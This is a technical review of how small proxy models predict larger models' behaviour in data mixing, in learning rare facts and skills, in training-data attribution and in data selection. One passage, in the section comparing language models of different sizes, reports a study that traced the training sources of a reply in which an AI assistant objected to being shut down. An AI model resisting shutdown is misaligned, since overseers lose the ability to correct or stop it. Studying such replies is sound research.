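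Searching for the best mixture adds another error. A fitted formula overestimates how well some mixtures will perform and underestimates others, so picking the mixture with the best prediction favours those it overestimates. *Olmix* compared the exact predicted optimum with a mixture chosen using a penalty for moving away from the natural proportions. The exact optimum had the best predicted score for 30M models, but the penalised mixture did better when the researchers trained 1B models.

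Missing the optimum by a little usually raises the loss only slightly, because near the bottom of a smooth curve the extra loss grows with the square of the distance. Under the additive law in the example, moving from a share of 50% to 40% raises the loss by only 0.004, while moving to 20% raises it by 0.038. This is why Kang and colleagues could find a different best mixture at each training length but almost no difference in loss. An error of 85 percentage points, as in the WikiText experiment, is too large for this reasoning to apply.

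### The best mixture depends on the test

Two teams can also prefer different mixtures because they want different things from the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of their six mixtures barely changed with model size but changed a lot between validation sets. Of the six mixtures Kang and colleagues compared, their own had the best average perplexity at 3 billion tokens but did worst on code from GitHub.

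Shukor and colleagues show how much the choice of text for measuring loss can affect a larger model. They trained 7B models on 150 billion tokens, using one mixture chosen to minimise average loss on the training domains and another chosen to minimise loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality text normally used in later training. The OpenHermes mixture gave 37% on MMLU, and the other gave 32%. Equal shares gave 30%, and SlimPajama's standard proportions gave 25%, the same as guessing. Both searches used small models, so the five-point difference between their mixtures comes from the text used to measure loss.

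Even when losses follow the additive law, the best mixture can depend on scale if it is chosen by benchmark accuracy rather than loss. As a model's loss falls, its accuracy usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose a small model is just starting to solve easy mathematics problems, while a large one already solves nearly all of them. More mathematical text could lower the loss equally in both models but raise the accuracy of only the small one. A developer who wants the best average accuracy would then give the large model less mathematics. Li, Gu and Zhang optimised average accuracy, so part of the shift they report could come from the benchmarks.

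## Rare facts and skills that small models do not learn

A mixture search assumes that a proxy gains at least a little from every useful source. But if a source is full of rare facts, a small model may learn none of them, even though a larger model would learn most. This is hard to check with ordinary text, because nobody knows exactly how often a given fact or skill appears in it. Researchers therefore add invented material to the training data, so they can vary its frequency and the model's size separately.

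### Invented biographies in web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, degree subjects and employers. They described each person in five sentences, varying the wording and order, and mixed these biographies into FineWeb-Edu. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly.

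The table shows results averaged over three seeds for models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies. Random guessing would get about 0.4% right.

| Biographies' share of the training text | Details recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

When biographies made up 20% of the training data, each one appeared about 200 times, and the model still did no better than guessing. Gu and colleagues then trained it for 16 times as long, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and its accuracy stayed near zero.

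With the share held fixed, accuracy also stayed near zero until models reached a certain size, then rose quickly to above 60%. This threshold was lower when the share was larger.

A developer who added biographies to the training text of a model below the threshold would see only the harm. When 1.28 million biographies made up 30% of the text, a 410M model recalled 0.45% of the details, the same as guessing. Its web loss was 2.72, compared with 2.67 for a model trained on web text alone, and its average score on five benchmarks was 2.1 points lower. When biographies made up 40% of the text, a model of the same size recalled about 80% of the details.

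### Why a model leaves out facts it has room for

The 70M model was large enough to store the biographies, since it recalled 87% of their details when biographies made up 80% of the training text. Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack. They assume that a model can store a fixed number of bits and that training finds the use of those bits that gives the lowest loss.

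Each bit of capacity used for biographies lowers the loss by the same amount, which depends on how often each fact appears. A bit used for web text lowers the loss a lot at first, when the model is learning common words and grammar, but later bits lower it less and less. The model should therefore use bits only for web text until the next one would lower the loss less than a bit used for biographies. It should then store all the biographies before returning to web text.

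Let r be the biographies' share of the text and p the frequency of each fact within them. If the web loss falls with capacity M as A/M^α, the switch comes when

r·p = (1 − r)·αA / M^(α+1).

The left side is the value of a bit of biography, and the right side is the value of a bit of web text.

Suppose a set of legal facts takes 200 million bits to store, and models can store two bits per parameter, an earlier estimate that Gu and colleagues cite. Suppose also that web text is the better use of a model's capacity until web text takes up 800 million bits.

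| Parameters | Bits spent on web text | Bits spent on legal facts | Legal facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 100M | 0 | 0% |
| 400M | 800M | 0 | 0% |
| 450M | 800M | 100M | 50% |
| 500M | 800M | 200M | 100% |
| 3.2B | 6,200M | 200M | 100% |

A team tests the legal dataset by making it 5% of a 50M proxy's training text. The proxy learns no legal facts, and because it sees 5% less web text, its web loss rises by about 0.02 according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The team therefore rejects the dataset. The 3.2B target would have learned every legal fact, and its web loss would have risen by less than 0.01. Neither running more seeds nor using a 400M proxy would have changed the team's decision.

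The model in this example stores facts steadily once it passes the threshold. The change looks like a jump only because the facts take up so little of its capacity.

### How the threshold changes with size

Real training doesn't use a model's capacity perfectly, but the formula gives a testable prediction that a fact's threshold frequency should fall roughly in proportion to 1/M^(α+1) as models grow. Gu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies with widely varying frequencies and recorded the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, reasonably close to the predicted 1.283.

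At the measured rate, a target model 13 times larger than its proxy could learn facts that are about 20 times rarer. Khaddaj and colleagues tested roughly this size gap.

The threshold can also be sharp. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' share at 20% but removed the biographies of some of the 1.28 million people, so the remaining ones appeared more often. When they removed 37.5% of the people, a 410M model recalled 1.2% of the details. When they removed 44%, it recalled 39.8%, apparently as a share of the details for all 1.28 million people.

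The same trend appears with real facts in PopQA, a set of questions based on the Wikidata database. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact is. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, though the slope differed between families. When Gu and colleagues used the overall trend to estimate GPT-4's size, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters. The trend is too loose for a team to determine exactly where its own threshold lies.

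### Skills have thresholds too

Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for two simple skills: calculating the slope between two points and picking the largest of 30 numbers. A 70M model reached 60% accuracy at picking the largest number after fewer than 3,500 different examples. There are 10⁶⁰ possible lists, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, planted two other tasks in ordinary training text: comparing two items in a hidden order, and modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock. Each task had 10,000 examples, half for training and half for testing, and each example consisted of two arbitrary tokens and an answer. The models had between 4 million and 4 billion parameters and trained on up to 210 billion tokens. The planted examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch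 to one every ten batches.

Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rare in the training data. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to competition for capacity. In their simplified mathematical model, a network keeps the features with the highest product of frequency and importance, much like the rule that Mohri and colleagues used to explain the effects of junk text. Huang and colleagues also argue that small models forget rare examples before they can build on them. A rare example moves the parameters slightly in a useful direction, but updates from ordinary text undo the change. A larger model has already learned most of the common patterns, so ordinary text changes its parameters less.

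To measure this, the researchers inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and calculated the direction the parameters would have to move to improve on the task. They compared it with the direction of each update using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 1B model, the whole update had a similarity of 0.08 ± 0.02 when the examples appeared, and the part from ordinary text had a similarity of almost exactly 0. In the 20M model, ordinary text alone gave 0.10 ± 0.09. These chance overlaps were as large as the real signal in the 1B model, so the 20M model's training signal could not be distinguished from noise.

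Huang and colleagues found further evidence of forgetting by changing how the examples were spaced. They kept the total number the same but planted the examples in larger bunches with longer gaps between them. The task loss barely changed when the gaps were small but rose when they were larger. The knapsack argument alone doesn't predict this, because it depends only on how often the examples appear overall.

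On modular addition, some models memorised the training examples well before they began to answer new ones correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. This happened only in larger models that saw the task often enough. Huang and colleagues suggest that memorisation is necessary for learning a rare rule, because a model has to retain separate examples long enough to combine them. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test models beyond 4 billion parameters or models trained far past the usual ratio of tokens to parameters.

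### Likelihood doesn't solve the problem

Proxies that failed HellaSwag still ranked datasets well by loss, because they had partly learned the task. Below a threshold, a proxy may have no partial learning to measure. Gu and colleagues found thresholds in validation loss as well as in accuracy, so the sudden change isn't just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong.

Likelihood can make a dataset look useful even when the model has not learned the facts in it. A 410M model that had seen no biographies recalled 0.00% of the details. Models recalled about 0.4% when biographies made up 10% to 30% of their training data, which is the rate for guessing at random from the correct list of cities or universities. They had apparently learned what kind of answer fits each sentence, but not the correct answer for each person.

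That would raise the probability of the correct answers, so the dataset would get a better likelihood score. But that probability would rise just as much if every biography had the wrong details. A better test would compare the probability of the correct city with the probabilities of other cities on the same list.

### Small models as proxies for reasoning

Koh and colleagues designed rBridge for skills that small models can't yet demonstrate. It scores a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, a 1B model's accuracy was so noisy that it trended downwards with more training, while larger models improved.

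Koh and colleagues used rBridge scores from a 1B model to predict the accuracy of 13B and 32B models on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and programming. The average R² was 0.87 for the 13B model and 0.83 for the 32B model, compared with about 0.3 when they used the 1B model's accuracy instead. However, every model trained on the same data, and only the number of tokens varied. The results therefore show that rBridge can track progress during training, which is easier than choosing between datasets.

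They also trained 1B and 7B models on a second dataset and used the relationship from the first to predict the 7B model's accuracy. rBridge correctly predicted which dataset would do better on all five benchmarks tested, including MATH500, the only one where the second dataset did better. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one pair of datasets, and the predicted accuracy on CommonsenseQA was off by 9.7 percentage points.

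rBridge did much worse at ranking 18 finished reasoning models from different families, with an average rank correlation of 0.33 in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. A weighted combination of that paper's 80 measures reached 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fitting. But its researchers could not test whether the measures help choose training data for hard reasoning, because they knew of no suitable collection of models.

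These methods probably can't get around a threshold either. Written reasoning consists mostly of common words and steps, and a proxy's score can show which dataset teaches those better. But if a solution depends on a rare theorem that the proxy has not learned from either dataset, that part of the solution won't help distinguish the datasets.

### How much planted tasks resemble real data

The biographies all have the same format and frequency, so models start learning them at about the same size. Real sources contain both common and rare facts, which models would start learning at different sizes. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the jump less sharp. The average score might then improve smoothly with model size even though each fact has its own threshold. A proxy's ranking of sources could be accurate for their common content but not reflect the value of their rare content,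 which might be why larger models did better with more knowledge text in some mixture searches.

The planted shares are also unusually large. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens in the training data for OLMo 2, a family of open models from Ai2. But the relevant measure is how often each fact appears. At a 30% share, where the 70M model had only begun to learn the biographies, each one appeared about once every 100 million tokens. Many real facts are rarer, though a model can sometimes infer them from related text, unlike the details of random biographies.

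Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied how models learn to compare entities, such as whether France or Brazil is larger, from planted examples and from ordinary text. A 163M model learned to compare areas when planted examples made up 0.1% of its training data, but not at 0.01%. An OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters learned the correct method late in training without any planted examples. Across the four OLMo 2 sizes tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, which stages of learning appeared varied with the model's size and the task.

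Before learning to compare, the models tended to choose the country that appeared more often in their training data. Larger countries tend to appear more often, so this shortcut can beat guessing. A proxy model might therefore score better because it relies more on this shortcut, without getting any better at comparing.

Models of different sizes seem to learn skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. The order in which each model reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models, though the timing differed. A proxy might therefore indicate which skills models will learn next. But Liu and colleagues left out smaller models because these performed poorly, and most proxies have fewer than 410 million parameters.

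In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) used a 70M model to decide the order in which a 12B model should practise several simple skills. This reduced the training tokens needed by 31% on average, with a 95% interval of 5% to 51%. However, searching longer for a single fixed mixture on the 70M model did not steadily improve results on the 12B model. Each main run used fewer than a million tokens, so this is only weak evidence about full training.

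### Looking for a jump across several proxy sizes

A team can check for a threshold by training proxies of several sizes with and without the source. For example, it could train models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each, as Gu and colleagues did. The six runs would take about 2% of the compute needed to train a 10-billion-parameter target on 200 billion tokens. Much shorter runs would use less compute, but a proxy might then fail only because it had seen each fact too few times.

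The test questions should depend on facts found mainly in that source. The team should group the questions by how often each fact appears in the training text, because an average over all of them could hide a jump in accuracy between model sizes. If the 160M model scores at chance on a group and the 410M model answers many of its questions correctly, the threshold for learning those facts probably lies between the two sizes. The team should then ignore the smaller models' results on that source and expect the 10B model to learn still rarer facts.

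If every proxy scores at chance, the source may be useless, or the model size needed to learn from it may be above 410 million parameters. To investigate, the team can train the 410M model on a small random sample of the source, repeated so that the source's share of the training text stays the same. Each fact in the sample then appears more often. If accuracy jumps, the source contains facts that a larger model might learn at their normal frequency. Gu and colleagues proposed this kind of sampling to teach models more facts, not to test datasets, and the extra repetition could cause overfitting. The team should therefore confirm the result with a larger model trained on the full source.

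## Tracing predictions to training examples with a smaller model

When researchers plant invented biographies in the training text, they know which documents a model could have learned each fact from. With ordinary text, they have to infer this from the trained model. Data attribution methods score each training example by how much it contributed to a particular output, such as the answer to one test question. Developers use the scores to find bad examples, trace facts to their source and choose training data.

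The most direct way to measure how a training example affects a prediction is to retrain the model without that example and see what changes. This is infeasible for millions of documents, and even the faster methods need more compute as models grow. Researchers therefore often calculate each example's influence score on a small proxy and assume that the scores also hold for the target model. This assumption is harder to meet than the one behind ranking datasets with a proxy, because the two models have to agree about individual examples.

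### A linear datamodel with three examples

A datamodel predicts what a model's loss on one test item would be after training on a chosen part of the data, without doing the training. In a linear datamodel, each training example i has a fixed weight τᵢ, and the prediction for a subset D is the sum of the weights of the examples in it:

predicted loss = Σ τᵢ, for all i in D.

Suppose the test item is "The capital of Australia is", and there are three training examples. Example A is an encyclopedia entry that names Canberra, with a weight of −1.2. Example B is a news report from Canberra, with a weight of −0.1. Example C is a travel post that calls Sydney the capital, with a weight of +0.1. A model that has seen none of them has a loss of 3.0, which we add to each prediction. (The usual definition leaves out this constant because it doesn't affect the order of the predictions.)

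| Training subset | Predicted loss | Loss after real training |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.7 | 1.85 |
| A and C | 1.9 | 1.80 |
| B and C | 3.0 | 2.90 |

Adding up weights ignores how examples interact. If B also named Canberra as the capital, a model that had already learned this from A would gain little from B, but the datamodel would count both in full.

To find the weights directly, researchers train models on many random subsets, record each model's loss on the test item, and fit the weights by regression. This takes far too many training runs to be practical for a large model.

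### Influence functions and TRAK

Influence functions estimate how a trained model's weights would change if a training example were added or removed, without retraining the model. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them from statistics into deep learning in 2017, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended them to large language models.

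Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average training loss J. Now add an example z with a small weight ε. At the new minimum, the slopes must again cancel out:

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.

For this to stay true as ε rises from zero, the parameters must move at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss f gives the effect on the test item:

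influence = −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

Adding one more copy of z to N training examples corresponds to ε = 1/N. Suppose a model has a single parameter, the test loss has a slope of 3, the loss on z has a slope of 2, and H is 4. The influence is −3 × 2/4 = −1.5. With a million training examples, one extra copy of z lowers the test loss by 0.0000015.

Without H, the formula reduces to the gradient alignment that Wang and colleagues measured, with the sign reversed. H accounts for how much changing the model's parameters in each direction would raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

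The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best solution. Large networks have many equally good solutions, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a modified H and estimate only how the model would change if it fitted z slightly better while staying close to its current parameters and outputs.

Khaddaj and colleagues used a related method called TRAK, which has five steps.

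1. Train a model and express its output on each example as the log odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability it gives that answer.
2. Compute the gradient of the log odds for each example. Near the trained parameters, the network behaves roughly like a logistic regression with these gradients as its inputs, and statisticians have long had a formula for how leaving out one example changes a logistic regression.
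3. Shorten each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. For language models, this reduced hundreds of millions of numbers to 15,360.
4. Score training example i for test item z as φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ, where φ(z) and φᵢ are the shortened gradients and Φ is the matrix of shortened gradients for all the training examples. The middle term plays the same part as H⁻¹.
5. Repeat with several separately trained models and average the scores, because a single run is noisy.

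A proxy saves less compute when tracing predictions than when comparing datasets. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that training a 760M language model takes 34 times as much compute as training a 125M one, but that training and attribution together take only about 6 times as much. Attribution takes most of the compute because TRAK needs a gradient for every sequence in a pool of 80 million text sequences, while each model trains on only a small part of that pool. For the 125M model, attribution takes about 200 times as much compute as training.

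### Testing attributions by retraining

The linear datamodeling score measures how well a set of weights predicts the results of real training runs. Researchers draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and retrain the target on each one. They calculate the Spearman correlation between the target's actual losses on a test item and the losses the weights predict, then average it over many test items. To test a proxy, they take the weights from the proxy but still retrain the target.

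In the example with three subsets, the weights predict the order 1, 2, 3, but the real losses have the order 2, 1, 3. The score is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5.

Khaddaj and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers, not language models, using ResNets with layers of different widths. On ImageNet, the score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with proxies about 1,000 times smaller than the target. On CIFAR-10, it dropped greatly only when the proxies were more than 1,000 times smaller.

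The caption of the graph of these results gives the datasets as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it must be wrong, because the main text and the graph's labels give ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 has its own graph in the appendix. The text also describes the widest networks as 10,000 times wider than the narrowest on ImageNet and 100,000 times wider on CIFAR-10. According to the appendix, the widths differed by factors of only 32 and 128. Parameter counts differed by factors of about 750 and 16,000.

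### What a score of 0.2 means

A score of 0.21 is low. If the predicted and actual losses follow bell curves, attributions with this score rank two random subsets correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 56% for a score of 0.19. The smallest ImageNet proxy therefore predicts the target's behaviour nearly as well as the target itself does, but neither is much better than guessing.

The two models can also have similar scores but give different attributions. If two sets of weights each have a correlation of 0.2 with the true weights, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.92 to 1. Khaddaj and colleagues compared the attributions directly on CIFAR-10. The table shows how well each network's ranking of the training images agreed with the largest network's, which had 714 million parameters.

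| Network's parameters | Times smaller than the largest | Rank correlation of attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 179 million | 4 | 0.70 |
| 11 million | 64 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 million | 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 0.04 million | 16,000 | 0.14 |

The network that was 1,000 times smaller still predicted the target's losses fairly well, yet it ranked the training images quite differently. This may be partly because most training images hardly affect the prediction for any given test image, so their order is mostly noise. The rankings matched better for the images that mattered most. For one photograph of a great white shark, many of the same training images ranked as the most helpful and the most harmful in three ResNets of very different widths.

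Khaddaj and colleagues give two reasons for the low scores: the methods for estimating weights are imperfect, and training is random. The randomness limits the score even for perfect weights. If the choice of subset contributes a variance of s² to the target's losses and the random seed contributes σ², the highest possible correlation is about

√(s² / (s² + σ²)).

If the seed causes three quarters of the variance, the limit is 0.5. Retraining the target with nine seeds per subset and averaging the losses would raise the limit to 0.87, but a measured score of 0.2 would rise only to about 0.35. The remaining gap between 0.35 and 0.87 would come from errors in the weights or from effects that don't add up. This matters for proxies because, as Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge, a better estimator might show a larger difference between small and large models.

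### A similar loss can hide different attributions

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that a proxy's design can matter more than its size. The target model was a nine-layer ResNet that told cats from dogs. Attributions from another network of the same design scored 0.32, and those from a simplified ResNet with 66 times fewer parameters scored 0.21. Those from an 18-layer ResNet with twice as many parameters as the target scored only 0.10.

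They also trained proxies to imitate the target's outputs. The outputs became more alike, but the attribution scores hardly changed. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) saw something similar when they compressed a small four-layer network in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*. With mild compression, the loss stayed fairly stable, but the ranking of training examples by influence got worse much faster.

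These results make sense because a loss depends on a model's outputs, while an attribution depends on how those outputs would change if the model's parameters changed. Two models can give the same answer with the same confidence and still be affected differently by training on another example. So the high loss correlations between small and large language models are not evidence that their attributions agree.

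### Language models of different sizes

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues compared influential training passages across four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they traced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. The 20 most influential passages for the smallest model shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. The top passages for the largest model included a scene with a spaceship's lonely computer and a story about a man trying to survive in a desert.

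Other test items showed the same change. For a word problem about selling clips, one of the most influential passages for the smallest model was a legal text about clips on an elevator, while those for the largest model contained worked mathematics. The researchers also translated two of the test items into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, English passages that had influenced the original items had almost no effect on the translations, but their effect grew with model size.

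Simple facts were an exception. With both the smallest and the largest model, tracing the statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index led to passages containing that fact. Tracing with a small proxy might therefore find the source of a fact but miss the texts behind a more abstract answer.

This comparison is suggestive but informal. Grosse and colleagues chose the test items themselves, and many of the replies came from an assistant larger than any of the four models. They checked their estimates against the answer to the narrower question described earlier and did not retrain a model without the passages.

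There have been few direct tests on language models since then. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the influence of the same documents on a 7B and a 35B model. The average Pearson correlation between the two models' scores was 0.02, and it was low even for a question that both models answered in the same words. Within a single model, the scores for two different questions could have a correlation of 0.38 (7B) or 0.35 (35B), so the scores were not pure noise. Still, some of the agreement within a model could come from errors that affect all its scores in the same way.

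In an appendix, Khaddaj and colleagues also compared attribution scores between three sizes of language model. Here each score estimates how much one training sequence affects overall performance on a benchmark. The table gives the rank correlations across 80 million sequences.

| Models compared | LAMBADA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| 125M and 350M | 0.22 | 0.087 |
| 350M and 760M | 0.28 | 0.089 |
| 125M and 760M | 0.16 | 0.054 |

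On SQuAD, the agreement between attributions from different model sizes was close to zero, although even a 57M model's average loss correlated at about 0.81 with the 760M model's across ten datasets. But the attributions for each size came from only three models, each trained on a different random part of the data, so two independent sets of 760M models might also disagree a lot. Without comparing two such sets, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from size.

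Zhang and colleagues measured the linear datamodeling score for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 4,656 passages from Wikipedia and retrained on 50 random subsets of them. Attributions from GPT-2 itself scored 0.169. Those from a compressed version with 82 million parameters scored 0.165, and those from a model with 3.7 million scored 0.104. This resembles the results for image classifiers, but GPT-2 is smaller than many of the proxies that developers use.

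In another of their tests, a pretrained GPT-2 that had not yet trained on the passages gave slightly better attributions than one that had (0.182 against 0.161). These scores may therefore depend more on general similarity between passages than on what the model learned from them. That would help explain why a smaller model can do almost as well.

The biggest problem may be error in the influence estimates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged and, more fundamentally, that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. If the influence scores for both the small and large models are mostly error, the scores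 will disagree even when the models learned from the same documents.

### Why whole datasets are easier to compare

One training passage usually has a tiny effect on a large language model. Grosse and colleagues estimated that adding another copy of a passage rarely raised the log probability of a whole reply by more than 0.1. For a reply of 100 tokens, an increase of 0.1 lowers the average loss by 0.001 per token, which a change of random seed could easily hide.

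A dataset can still have a large effect, because many small effects add up. Suppose each document in a dataset lowers the target's loss by 0.01 units on average, and a proxy's estimate for each document has an independent error of about 1 unit. For a single document, the error is 100 times the effect. For a million documents, the effects add up to 10,000 units, but the errors partly cancel and come to about 1,000. The proxy would correctly show that the dataset helps, even though its estimate for any one document was almost all error.

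The linear datamodeling score doesn't benefit from this averaging. It compares random subsets of the same data, which contain nearly the same mix of helpful and harmful examples. Relative to the errors, the subsets' true effects therefore differ about as little as those of single examples. A proxy could score low on this test and still be good at comparing Wikipedia with computer code.

Averaging also can't remove an error that many documents share. If a small model overrates every page that repeats words from the test question, adding more of those pages makes the error larger. The results of Grosse and colleagues suggest that small models may overrate such pages when the question is abstract.

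Low agreement across all documents might matter less if the models agreed on the few most influential ones. In Grosse and colleagues' 22B model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the test item. The rank correlations for SQuAD and LAMBADA weight every sequence equally, so they could be low even if the models agreed on the most influential sequences. The Pearson correlation between the 7B and 35B models gives more weight to extreme scores, but it was still close to zero.

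A team that wants to trace an answer with a proxy should first calculate the scores with two separately trained models of the proxy's size. If the two sets of scores disagree on individual documents, the proxy can't reliably identify the target's sources either. The team could then add up the scores for each kind of source, such as textbooks or forum posts, and check whether the totals are more stable.

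## Choosing training data with a small model for a larger one

Developers use small models to choose individual training examples for larger ones, even though attribution scores from small and large language models barely agree. The small model, called the selector, scores every example in a large pool, and the developer trains the larger model, called the target, on the examples with the best scores. The score can be an attribution score or a simpler measure, such as how well the selector predicts the text.

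Selecting training data with a small model is harder than using one to rank finished recipes. The selector has to build the dataset from millions of separate judgements, and the larger model is usually the first to be trained on the result. But most of those judgements don't have to be right, because many different subsets of a large pool can be almost equally good.

### Why beating random selection shows so little

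Suppose each document in a pool has some true value for the target, with a standard deviation of 1, and the selector's scores have a correlation of r with those values. If both follow bell curves, keeping the top 10% by score raises the average value of the training documents by

gain ≈ 1.75 × r.

A perfect selector gains 1.75, one with r = 0.3 gains 0.53, and one with r = 0.1 gains 0.18. Over millions of documents, chance hardly affects these averages, so even a poor selector will beat random selection. (The formula assumes that the documents' values add up, which ignores overlap between them.)

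An experiment that compares a small selector only with random selection therefore shows little more than that r is above zero. To find out how well the small model's choices suit the target, researchers also need a selector of the target's own size. They can then calculate

share of the gain kept = (small selector − random) / (target-size selector − random),

where each term is the score of a target trained on the data chosen that way.

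Two selectors can perform equally well while choosing mostly different documents. If both have r = 0.3 and their errors are unrelated, they produce the same gain but share only about 13% of their chosen documents, compared with 10% by chance. Low agreement on individual documents therefore does not prove that the small selector chose worse.

As in a mixture search, picking the highest-scoring documents favours those whose scores are too high. If each score is the true value plus an independent error, and the correlation r between scores and true values is 0.3, the real benefit of the chosen documents is 9% of what their scores predict. Errors shared by many documents are worse. For example, a selector that scores difficult mathematics as noise will discard nearly all of it.

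### DsDm with selectors of three sizes

Khaddaj and colleagues compared small selection models with one the same size as the target model. They used DsDm, which selects training data using attribution scores. DsDm takes sample questions from a task, uses TRAK to estimate how much each training sequence affects the loss on each question, and averages these estimates, called weights, over the questions. A linear datamodel predicts the loss by adding up weights, so choosing the n sequences with the lowest averages gives the lowest predicted loss.

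The selectors had 125, 350 and 760 million parameters, and the target had 760 million. Each selector chose about 9% of a pool of 80 million sequences, which was the amount the target needed for a compute-optimal run. The researchers made separate selections for SQuAD and LAMBADA and tested the targets on questions not used for selection.

The target did much better than one trained on a random sample with every selector, even the 125M model, which used 34 times less training compute than the target. Khaddaj and colleagues report that the improvement did not drop until the selector's training compute was about 4 times less than the target's, the ratio for the 350M model. With only three sizes, it's hard to say exactly where the decline begins.

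The rank correlations between the 125M and 760M attributions were so low that the small selector probably achieved this with mostly different text. If the scores follow bell curves, the two selections shared about 15% of their sequences for LAMBADA and 11% for SQuAD, compared with 9% by chance. The overlap could be larger if the two models' scores matched more closely for the most helpful sequences than for the rest.

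The decline at 4 times less compute is compatible with the loss correlations, which stayed high on most tests at 175 times less, because recognising a good dataset is easier than finding one. The loss experiments trained the small model on each finished dataset, and most of the datasets were very different from each other. The selection experiment used the small model to search a single pool for the best sequences, based on noisy estimates of each sequence's effect.

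The two experiments also measure different things. Suppose a target model has a loss of 3.00 after training on random data, 2.80 on the small selector's choice and 2.70 on the large selector's choice. The small selector has achieved two thirds of the large selector's gain. A proxy trained on each of the three datasets might rank them correctly, with a correlation close to 1, but that would not show whether the small selector could have found the large selector's dataset.

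A team can build several datasets with different selectors, then train a small proxy model on each one and another on a random sample. The team can then at least reject any selection that does worse than the random sample.

Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that, at this scale, training one 125M DsDm selector and scoring the pool takes about 6 times the compute of the target run, and that using a 760M selector takes 38 times. They used three models of each size, which triples both figures. DsDm saves compute overall only if the target model is much larger or the team reuses the scores.

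### Scoring text by perplexity

A much simpler score is the selector's perplexity on a document, which is low when the text is easy to predict. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Less is More* on 7.6 billion tokens of web text, using selectors with 124 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They kept the easiest, middle or hardest part of the text and trained a 124-million-parameter target model on it. The easiest text worked worst, and the middle generally worked best. Two more complex scores, based on memorisation and on prediction errors early in training, did about as well as random selection.

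The 52B selector's best choice gave the target a perplexity 2.2% lower than the best choice of a 124M selector, which was the same size as the target. A selector of the target's size therefore isn't necessarily the best available. However, the larger selectors had also trained on far more data, and a selector's training data matters too. A 124M selector trained on Wikipedia gave a result 0.69% better than one trained on web pages.

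Marion and colleagues then trained a 1.5B-parameter target, but only on data selected by the 52B model. The benefit of that data carried over from the 124M target to the larger one, but the experiment didn't test whether a small selector works for a large target. The 124M selector may not have helped even the small target, since the 52B selector's best data improved on the full dataset by only about 1%.

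In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) tested whether small models can select training data for larger ones. They trained selectors with 125 million parameters on 26 billion tokens, then used them to choose half the text for training models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They kept the text with the highest perplexity from the Pile and the text in the middle of the perplexity range from Dolma. The table shows average accuracy across five groups of tasks, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

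| Data and target | No selection | Half chosen by a 125M model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 1B | 13.73 | 15.62 | 1.89 |
| The Pile, 3B | 18.63 | 20.67 | 2.04 |
| Dolma, 1B | 13.84 | 15.35 | 1.51 |
| Dolma, 3B | 19.20 | 19.79 | 0.59 |

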